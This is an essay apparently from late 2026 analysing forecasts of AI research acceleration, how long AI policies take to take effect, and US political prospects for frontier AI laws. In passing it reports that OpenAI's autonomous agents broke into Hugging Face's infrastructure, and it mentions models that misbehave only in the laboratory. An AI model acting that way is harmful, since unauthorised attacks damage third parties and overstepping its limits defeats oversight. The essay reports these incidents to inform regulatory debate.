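The forecasts moved in November mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

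Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses METR tried, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer.

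The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, by a different method. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Ord points out that Anthropic's Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which may have caused a one-off jump in the scores. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details might help other companies speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That's a reasonable concern, but because of the redactions, outsiders can verify only a modest speed-up and have to rely on METR's judgement for the rest.

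The difference between 1.4 and 2 is bigger than it looks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling a company's progress takes much more than a doubling of its researchers' speed. Suppose that progress normally comes half from more training compute and half from better algorithms. If overall progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so working faster helps them only up to a point. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

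$$A = \sqrt{L \times E}$$

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, a company needs nine times the research labour to triple the rate at which it improves its algorithms. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. On that estimate, a researcher at Anthropic now does about ten days' work in a day. But if the true speed-up is 1.4, the same calculation gives only a little over three times the labour, before any allowance for harder ideas.

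Anthropic's employees say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits the higher figure. This is weak evidence, because the number comes partly from informal polls on Slack (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and concluded that the results were little use for judging risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

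Anthropic has also set a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as roughly two years of progress in one. In August it said it was below that threshold, and METR calculated a rate of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold, but judged the risk of catastrophe from them to be low. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the acceleration threshold.

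OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks alone. Between March and October 2026, their estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI says that people remain central to its research.

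In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts should use data like this instead of benchmarks. He calculates that AI reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Real tasks are messier than test questions, and part of the gap is because METR's human times come from people new to the task, who take much longer than experts who already do that work.

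If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, a 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by only about 20 months. More seriously, Naam claims that the real-world horizon also grew much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October. Four months is a short period, but if that pace continues, the gap will keep widening and the forecasts for 2027 will be badly wrong.

Naam's figures don't contradict METR's finding, though. METR learned that most of the speed-up at Anthropic came from AI assisting researchers rather than working alone. An assistant that fails one task in five can't replace an expert, but it can still save the expert a lot of time if the expert notices the failures. So the evidence that AI is speeding up research is stronger than the evidence that it will soon take the research over.

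METR's late-November update similarly found that models kept improving exponentially on tasks with answers that a computer can check, but did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study is a large part of research, so models would need much better judgement to become superhuman AI researchers.

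Some people have read more into METR's work than it contains. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, for example, cites its study of Anthropic among the evidence that companies could fully automate AI R&D as soon as 2027. That date isn't among METR's main conclusions, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It comes from forecasters who extrapolate from METR's findings. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident.

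### The interval after automation

The time left for policy depends on both when AI automates AI research and how soon vastly stronger systems follow. Suppose automation happens in mid-2027. If the stronger systems arrive six months later, a law that takes effect in January 2029 will be a year too late to govern their development. If they arrive three years later, the same law will already have been in effect for 18 months.

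The length of the interval depends on whether AI systems improve faster than research gets harder. Suppose that one round of improvement takes six months, that the next round needs twice as much research, and that the improved AI does research three times as fast. The next round will take four months and the one after that less than three. If this continued, any number of rounds would fit into 18 months. But if the improved AI is only one and a half times as fast, the next round will take eight months and the one after that nearly eleven, so progress will slow down even though AI is doing all the research.

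Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's study strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. A doubling of the pace shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped AI labour from being useful so far, but the shortage could still limit its usefulness later.

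Most published estimates of the time between automated AI research and much more advanced AI are short. Lifland and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 and that AI better than top experts at nearly everything will follow before 2028, a gap of less than a year. Kwa's model reaches automation later, but in most of its runs research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, only two or three years after his median date for automation.

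In an earlier paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. So even people who study this possibility closely see a substantial chance that institutions would still have time to react.

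These estimates concern AI capabilities, and Narayanan argues that the economy could take much longer to change. But developers also need time during the interval. Rodriguez points out that each faster round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one. Wiblin wants to slow development while models are around human level, because companies could then test them and check their work. If he's right, an extra year at that stage would be more useful than one before it.

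### How much weight one median can bear

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. That December it released a new model that put full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because the group expected AI to speed up research less before then. In 2026 it moved its dates earlier. METR's study implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of this below 4% three months before.

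A surprise that large is a reason both to change a forecast and to doubt the new one. Lifland and his colleagues couldn't establish why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly, with a warning that there might be errors. Their methods also give different dates for a superhuman AI researcher. Their old model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Extrapolating the recent pace of progress gives July to September 2027, and extrapolating how much staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028.

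Other forecasters have made similar mistakes. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. A model reached about half that within weeks, and by March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He now says he was seriously wrong and has moved towards expecting superintelligence within one to two years.

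These errors were all in the same direction, so the next one might be too. But *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that developers have been getting rapid gains by spending more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and that growth will slow once this takes up a sizeable share of their computing budgets. Shortages of chips and power could also slow growth.

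Someone planning a policy should use the whole distribution of a forecast, not only its median. Suppose a legislator trusts two forecasters equally. One has a median of 2028 for automated AI research and gives it a 60% chance of arriving before 2029. The other has a median of 2044 and gives it a 10% chance. Averaging the medians gives 2036, which makes a law that takes effect in January 2029 look comfortably early. Averaging the probabilities gives a 35% chance that AI research will be automated before the law takes effect.

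## How long does an AI policy take to have an effect?

The lead times of recent AI policies range from two weeks to more than seven years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and companies won't have to meet some of its requirements until August 2028. The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and its rules were in force within two weeks.

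People who say policy is too slow for AI usually have legislation in mind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He calls the latter powerful AI, and it could arrive before the economy has changed much. He welcomed politicians' new interest in AI but worried that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology. CFG makes a similar argument about Europe, where national and EU institutions both slow lawmaking. It also warns that if AI speeds up AI research, rules could be obsolete within months of taking effect.

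These complaints fit the AI Act well, but they fit some other policies badly.

| Policy | Proposed | Adopted | When it applies | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | First bans February 2025; duties for general-purpose models August 2025, with powers to enforce them August 2026; high-risk duties December 2027 and August 2028 | 5.3 years to enforcement for general-purpose models, over 7 years to the last high-risk duties |
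| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Nearly 2 years |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 2025–26 session | 2026 | Independent audits from 2028 | At least 18 months after passage |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
| White House accord | No public draft | 29 September 2026 | Developers to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 (voluntary) | 3 months |
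| Federal framework for testing models | Ordered in June 2026 | August 2026 | August 2026 (voluntary) | 2 months |
| US chip export controls | No public draft | October 2022 | October 2022 | 2 weeks |

Some of these figures understate how long the policy took because they leave out earlier legislation. California's SB 53 followed SB 1047, which the same state senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took almost two years to get a frontier AI law into force. The Commerce Department could restrict chips without a new vote in Congress because a 2018 law already gave it the authority. That law also exempts export rules from most of the procedure that slows down other regulations.

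The AI Act's five years, by contrast, overstate how long its rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4 took to become enforceable. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no specific rules for these models. National governments added some in late 2022 and negotiators rewrote them in 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so those rules took less than four years. If the EU had passed the original proposal quickly, it would have had a law in force sooner, but without specific rules for the models that now worry people most.

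### Where the time goes

Drafting can be quick. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack started inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, so the bill might not have covered it.

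Passage is the least predictable step. A bill in Congress expires when that Congress ends, so any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 must start again. This happened to the Take It Down Act, which makes online platforms remove intimate images, including AI fakes, posted without the subject's consent. Senators introduced it in June 2024 and had to reintroduce it after it lapsed at the end of that year. It became law in May 2025, and platforms then had a year to set up a removal process. It took 23 months from introduction to that deadline, even though almost nobody in Congress opposed the bill. Frontier AI bills are more contentious, and from January 2027 Democrats will control Congress while a Republican holds the White House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports some bipartisan interest in new laws but describes their scope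 and timing as uncertain.

A statute often leaves the details to an agency. American agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments from the public and then publish a final rule, which can easily take more than a year. Legislators can set a deadline, and the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days, but the work can still run late. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was due in May 2025 and came out in July. The technical standards for high-risk systems were so late that the EU postponed the duties that depended on them.

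Governments then need people who can do the work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models, has never been authorised by Congress. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a June 2026 proposal to authorise it and give it $100 million a year for three years. Private testers could do some of the work, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer argues they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. California is trying to get more testers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has told agencies to fast-track two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess models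 and one creating a register of AI auditors.

Lawsuits can then delay a policy, including one meant to limit regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding as part of a campaign against state AI laws. By June that campaign had stalled in the courts, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

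Enforcement may start later than the duties. Developers of new general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't fine anyone for ignoring them. California's SB 53 carried penalties from the first day, but the state was still working out how to implement the law more than a year after it passed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

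### Which steps can go faster

The wait between passing a law and applying it is the easiest delay to shorten, because legislators choose its length. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But California gave companies about three months to prepare, while New York gave them a year. Illinois won't require annual audits until 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a guide for AI companies and their business partners. Some of that extra time is reasonable, because an audit needs qualified auditors and publishing a safety framework doesn't. It is harder to see why New York needed four times as long as California for similar duties, especially when many of the same companies had already prepared for California's law.

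Governments can also act first and face legal challenges afterwards. California's experts have recommended that officials be able to halt a model if there is compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The state would first need to pass a new law. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so one passed in 2027 would ordinarily apply from January 2028, though a two-thirds majority can make a law effective at once.

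Congress can save time by attaching a measure to a bill it passes every year. Members of both parties are trying to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Executive action is even faster. Press reports on 29 October 2026 set off a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that allegedly helped restricted chips reach China. Eighteen days later, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in other countries. A week later, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them.

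But this was quick only when counted from the scandal. Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The rental loophole was four years old, because the 2022 controls covered chip exports but not remote access to chips. Nvidia also got round those controls within weeks by selling Chinese customers a version of its chip with slower connections, which Commerce took a year to restrict. A rule can therefore be in force long before it has its intended effect.

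Officials can undo quick decisions just as quickly. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chips. By the following May, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although Lau and colleagues note that none had shipped by then. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the export order against Anthropic forced it to disable its frontier models for only nineteen days.

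Policies made quickly can also be less open. An executive order of 2 June told agencies to design a framework under which developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other partners. The agencies finished the framework in August, but CBS News reported in September that they still hadn't published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). De Mooy suspects that developers went along with the process mainly because resisting the government would have been worse for them. The process may well produce useful tests, but outsiders can't tell what standard a model has to meet or whether the framework has changed any developer's decision.

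These cases show that governments can act as fast as AI companies release models, but they are much weaker evidence that governments can regulate how companies build those models. Commerce can stop a sale in a day because it only has to prohibit it. Making every frontier developer test its models, report incidents and keep people involved in research requires standards, staff and regular inspections. Amodei and CFG are mostly right about that sort of policy.

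Amodei's account also suggests that the year's lag was partly deliberate. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious dangers from AI but couldn't tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It thought detailed rules might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks, so it supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, which would help legislators write better rules later. Amodei now wants mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block dangerous models. A quicker legislature in 2024 might not have passed the law he wants today. He does run a company that such a law would regulate, and it had commercial reasons to prefer lighter rules at the time.

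CFG has a similar difficulty, because it thinks the AI Act took too long but also that parts of it may be premature and could lock Europe into the wrong approach. It proposes giving governments more technical expertise and making rules easier to revise. CFG expected the Act to be hard to amend, but the EU put new dates for the high-risk rules into force only about eight months after proposing its Digital Omnibus. That change gave companies more time, so it is only modest evidence that the EU could tighten the Act as quickly.

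### What developers do before a law binds them

Lead time ends when a policy changes what developers do, which can happen before it has any legal force. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the EU's code of practice in the summer of 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them, but Meta refused. Early compliance is usually limited in this way because the companies most willing to change are those whose behavior least needs changing.

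The White House accord has a similar problem. The chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with President Trump, so it covers most frontier AI development in the US. But WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* notes that it relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The White House has since set the 31 December deadline for hiring external auditors. A company can meet it by signing a contract, but a useful audit also needs time, access to the models and somebody prepared to act on bad results. Still, if the companies meet the deadline, they'll have auditors at least a year before Illinois requires audits.

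Political pressure can change what companies do even without a specific rule. Before its chief executive testified to Congress in December, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were. Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* that Anthropic delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay while proposing legislation, but the company had recently had several hacking incidents of its own, so the delay may have had nothing to do with any future law.

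A start date can also encourage companies to release models early to delay having to comply. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from release. A developer with a model nearly ready that summer therefore had a reason to release it a few weeks early. Longer notice gives companies more time to prepare, but also more time to move releases ahead of the start date.

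### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills to consider. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

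The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill grew out of a bipartisan draft from June that would have overridden state rules on frontier models for three years. In November Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, outlined a new version that would keep stricter state rules in place and, according to Politico, add audits of recursive self-improvement. Her Republican co-author hasn't signed on to it.

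Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The licence requirement would apply earlier than an emergency order, which officials can use only after someone has noticed a danger. But it may not help if the danger comes from a model that a company uses only internally.

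The SAFE AI Act covers that case. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet federal standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a stated level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Two Democrats and a Republican sponsor the bill. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models.

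Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but say its biggest problem is time. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. The sponsors released the text as a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, so these dates may change. Under the draft, most of the bill would apply from July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027, which would be remarkably fast, or from mid-2029 if Congress took a year.

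The early emergency power is of limited help because, for the first 18 months, the Commerce Secretary would probably have no evaluators inside the company when deciding whether to halt a model. Officials would depend on voluntary tests, incident reports under state laws and whatever the developer chose to tell them. They could respond to a visible disaster, but they might miss a model that misbehaved only in the laboratory.

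Sponsors could fix part of this by starting different measures at different times. Companies could start reporting incidents within weeks, since large developers already do so in California. The government could send its first few evaluators to the leading laboratories while CAISI is still writing standards for everyone else. Liability could also start early, since it needs no inspectors. An 18-month wait is justified only for measures that depend on detailed rules and a large staff.

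### The chance that a policy starts first

A simple calculation shows how much these delays matter. Suppose that some milestone hasn't arrived yet and that, for as long as it hasn't, it has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the median forecast is *m* years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived halves every *m* years. A policy with a lead time of *L* years therefore starts before the milestone with this probability:

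$$P = 2^{-L/m}$$

The table applies the formula to three forecasts, counting from December 2026. The lead time is three months for the White House accord and 5.3 years for the AI Act's powers over general-purpose models. If Congress took a year to pass SAFE, the lead time would be about one year for SAFE's emergency powers and 2.5 years for most of its other measures.

| Forecast | Years to median | 3 months | 1 year | 2.5 years | 5.3 years |
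|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | 1.6 | 90% | 65% | 34% | 10% |
| Lifland: automated coder | 3.6 | 95% | 82% | 62% | 36% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts: AGI | 23.5 | 99% | 97% | 93% | 86% |

Cutting a policy's lead time from 2.5 years to one raises the chance that it takes effect before AGI by about 31 percentage points on Kokotajlo's forecast, but by only four on the expert panel's. Someone who agrees with Kokotajlo might therefore accept a very badly drafted law to save 18 months, while someone who expects AGI around 2050 has little reason to accept a badly drafted one.

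The rows give forecasts for different milestones, none of which is transformative AI, and the first two forecasts date from April, before METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the median for that milestone might be only 0.8 years away. If so, a policy that takes one year to start would have a 42% chance of starting before the milestone, and one that takes 2.5 years would have an 11% chance.

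The formula also assumes that the milestone is as likely to arrive next month as in any later month, if it hasn't arrived by then. Most forecasters think the chance will rise as AI improves. Suppose instead that the automated coder will arrive between 0.6 and 2.6 years from now, with every date in that range equally likely. The median is still 1.6 years, but the one-year policy now has an 80% chance of starting first, up from 65%, while the 2.5-year policy has a 5% chance, down from 34%. For anyone with a short and fairly confident forecast, the formula therefore understates the chance that a quick policy will start in time and greatly overstates the chance for a slow one.

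Lead times are uncertain as well. On Kokotajlo's forecast (and the original formula), a policy equally likely to take one year or four has a 41% chance of taking effect before transformative AI, compared with 34% for one certain to take the average of 2.5 years. The chance of a quick success raises the odds more than the risk of a long delay lowers them. This is somewhat encouraging for people working on bills that usually take years but occasionally pass quickly after an accident.

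All these figures assume that the policy eventually passes. They also count it as in time even if it starts only a day before the milestone, when the developer may already have trained the model in question. A law that limits how companies automate AI research needs to start early enough to affect the models they will use to automate it.

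## Can a missed political opportunity come back?

A short lead time helps only if somebody passes the policy. Governments had a good opportunity to pass AI rules in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and politicians wanted to be seen responding to it, but they made little use of that opportunity. Since July 2026 they have had a second one, with more public support and better-developed bills, but also a president who opposes binding rules.

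### How a policy window opens

The standard account of political opportunities comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists about health and transport policy in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that government makes a big change only when three conditions are met at the same time. Politicians must see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists must have a workable proposal. The political mood, which depends on elections, public opinion and pressure groups, must also be favourable.

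Problems, policy proposals and politics develop mostly independently. Specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about it, then attach it to whatever problem is in the news. In 2007 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a federal agency to protect people from dangerous financial products. Banks collapsed the following year, and in 2010 Congress created the agency.

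After one policy window closes, another often opens, but the wait can be long. Some windows open on a schedule, with elections and budgets, and others open without warning after accidents. Kingdon thought a window can close because politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, or because they try, fail and move on. It can also close because the news changes, a sympathetic official leaves, or nobody has a proposal ready.

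His theory explains how a subject gets serious attention better than it predicts which bills will pass, and windows are much easier to identify afterwards than at the time. But the theory helps explain why 2023 and 2026 were different. In 2023 AI had the public's attention, but most of the serious dangers were still predictions and the proposals were new. By late 2026 AI agents had carried out real attacks, Congress had several detailed bills, and voters had replaced the majority in both chambers.

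### The opening after ChatGPT

Leicht, who now studies AI politics at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in December 2024 that the political opportunity after ChatGPT had been too small for what safety advocates tried to achieve. California's governor had vetoed SB 1047 that September. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* recounts that large parts of the tech industry had fought the bill, although it covered only a narrow class of the most advanced models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, was still in force, but Leicht thought it was in danger. Trump revoked it seven weeks later, on his first day back in office.

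Leicht blamed part of this on advocates asking for rules before the dangers had appeared. To justify strict rules, they had to describe the dangers vividly, and some politicians came away believing that AI would soon help people make pathogens. When tests suggested that the models of the time were not much help, the advocates lost credibility. The rules would also have imposed costs immediately to prevent harms that nobody had yet suffered, which is hard to sell to voters.

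He also thought the fight had left a lasting opposition, because the bill's opponents now knew each other and which arguments worked, so they could organise faster next time. He would have preferred advocates to focus during the first window on government bodies such as the AI safety institutes, which drew much less resistance and could give trusted advice when the next window opened.

The next two years partly bore him out. America's institute survived the loss of Biden's order and was renamed CAISI, and the main bills now before Congress would build on the Commerce Department's testing work. But California got a second chance sooner than his argument would suggest. The governor signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law was weaker and left out, for example, SB 1047's requirement that companies be able to shut a model down. The organised opposition hadn't stopped SB 53,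 and the defeat of SB 1047 may even have helped by showing the bill's sponsor what the governor would accept.

Leicht conceded that his advice depended on the assumption that AI would become dangerous gradually enough for smaller accidents to come first. Anyone who thought 2023 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, published in January, Leicht (2026) expected the next opportunity to pass an AI law to come soon after the midterm elections. He argued that Democrats had good reason to wait until after the vote, because they could probably get a better law then and could campaign on the issue in the meantime. Once the new Congress sat, few members of either party would be content to have done nothing about AI. But around late 2027, presidential candidates would start using AI to set themselves apart from their rivals, and a candidate who wants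 to campaign on a problem has little reason to help solve it first. The opportunity would therefore last less than a year.

He wasn't confident that Congress would use the time well. If it feels pressure to act, it may accept a sweeping ban on state AI laws in exchange for a few narrow rules about current harms. So he advised advocates to tie safety measures to subjects voters already care about. For instance, a child safety law could require tests for deception and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), which would matter for more capable models too. Leicht's *Seductive Salience* made a related point in April with its subtitle, "AI politics will be about politics, not AI".

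### What changed in 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its infrastructure. A few days later OpenAI said that its own models were responsible, according to *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026). The attack gave politicians the sort of concrete problem that advocates had lacked in 2023. It also changed the problem, because the models had been running inside OpenAI and rules on testing a product before its release wouldn't have been enough. Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made this argument in a Fortune article, summarised in CSET's *Helen Toner* (2026).

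By 25 July, Leong (2026) had written in *What should the EA community be doing now* that the attack had greatly widened the range of ideas people would take seriously. Leong warned that this wouldn't last, because it hadn't lasted after ChatGPT. One reader replied that the attack was the first AI development his mother had heard of.

In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in a post that said his colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The same week, Anthropic said it had stopped several attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes Democrats loudly demanding new rules in response. Wiblin thinks Coxon's resignation and the Hugging Face attack built more support for action in Congress than anything else did. This is one observer's judgement, but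 the timing is consistent with it.

Then the industry's leaders asked to be slowed down, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for pacing on 12 September and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace automated AI development (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). On 23 September both chief executives addressed the UN Security Council, where Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*).

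In 2024 a politician who wanted to block SB 1047 could say that the people building AI opposed it. That argument is harder to make now, but people who agree that someone should slow the industry down may still oppose a particular law. Leicht and Singer point out that companies would first have to agree on what counts as slower and then on how to check it. The government would then have to back the deal and bind any company that refused. In mid-September Leicht thought Trump wasn't interested and Congress was unlikely to act in time.

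The public already favored caution. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, WPXI reported. Wiblin cites similar figures, with 67% saying too fast and 2% too slow, and says that about four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow development. We can't tell from a single poll how much of this concern the summer's events caused.

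On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took 56% of the House vote to the Republicans' 42%, the largest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Soon after the election, Wiblin said they had won at least 250 House seats. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House, and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The three remaining House seats depended on a recount in Minnesota and two runoffs in Louisiana, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026).

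AI's effect on the result is less clear. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC's exit poll, 23% of respondents said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. In a Wisconsin poll, they ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

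Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about electricity bills and have no opinion on whether AI should do AI research, although CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good tend to oppose data centres. The election is therefore better evidence that voters want Congress to confront AI companies than that they want any of the current frontier AI bills.

Members of Congress do seem to have taken it as a reason to act. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly work out what went wrong after an AI incident. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press she was more optimistic about federal rules than a year earlier. But the same report, carried by WPXI, found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain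 or whether it should override state laws.

### Votes, vetoes and money

A majority in both chambers isn't enough to pass most laws over the president's objection. Senators can delay most bills indefinitely with a filibuster, which takes 60 votes to end. If the president vetoes a bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override him. The table assumes that everyone votes and no Democrat defects.

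| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 of at least 173 |

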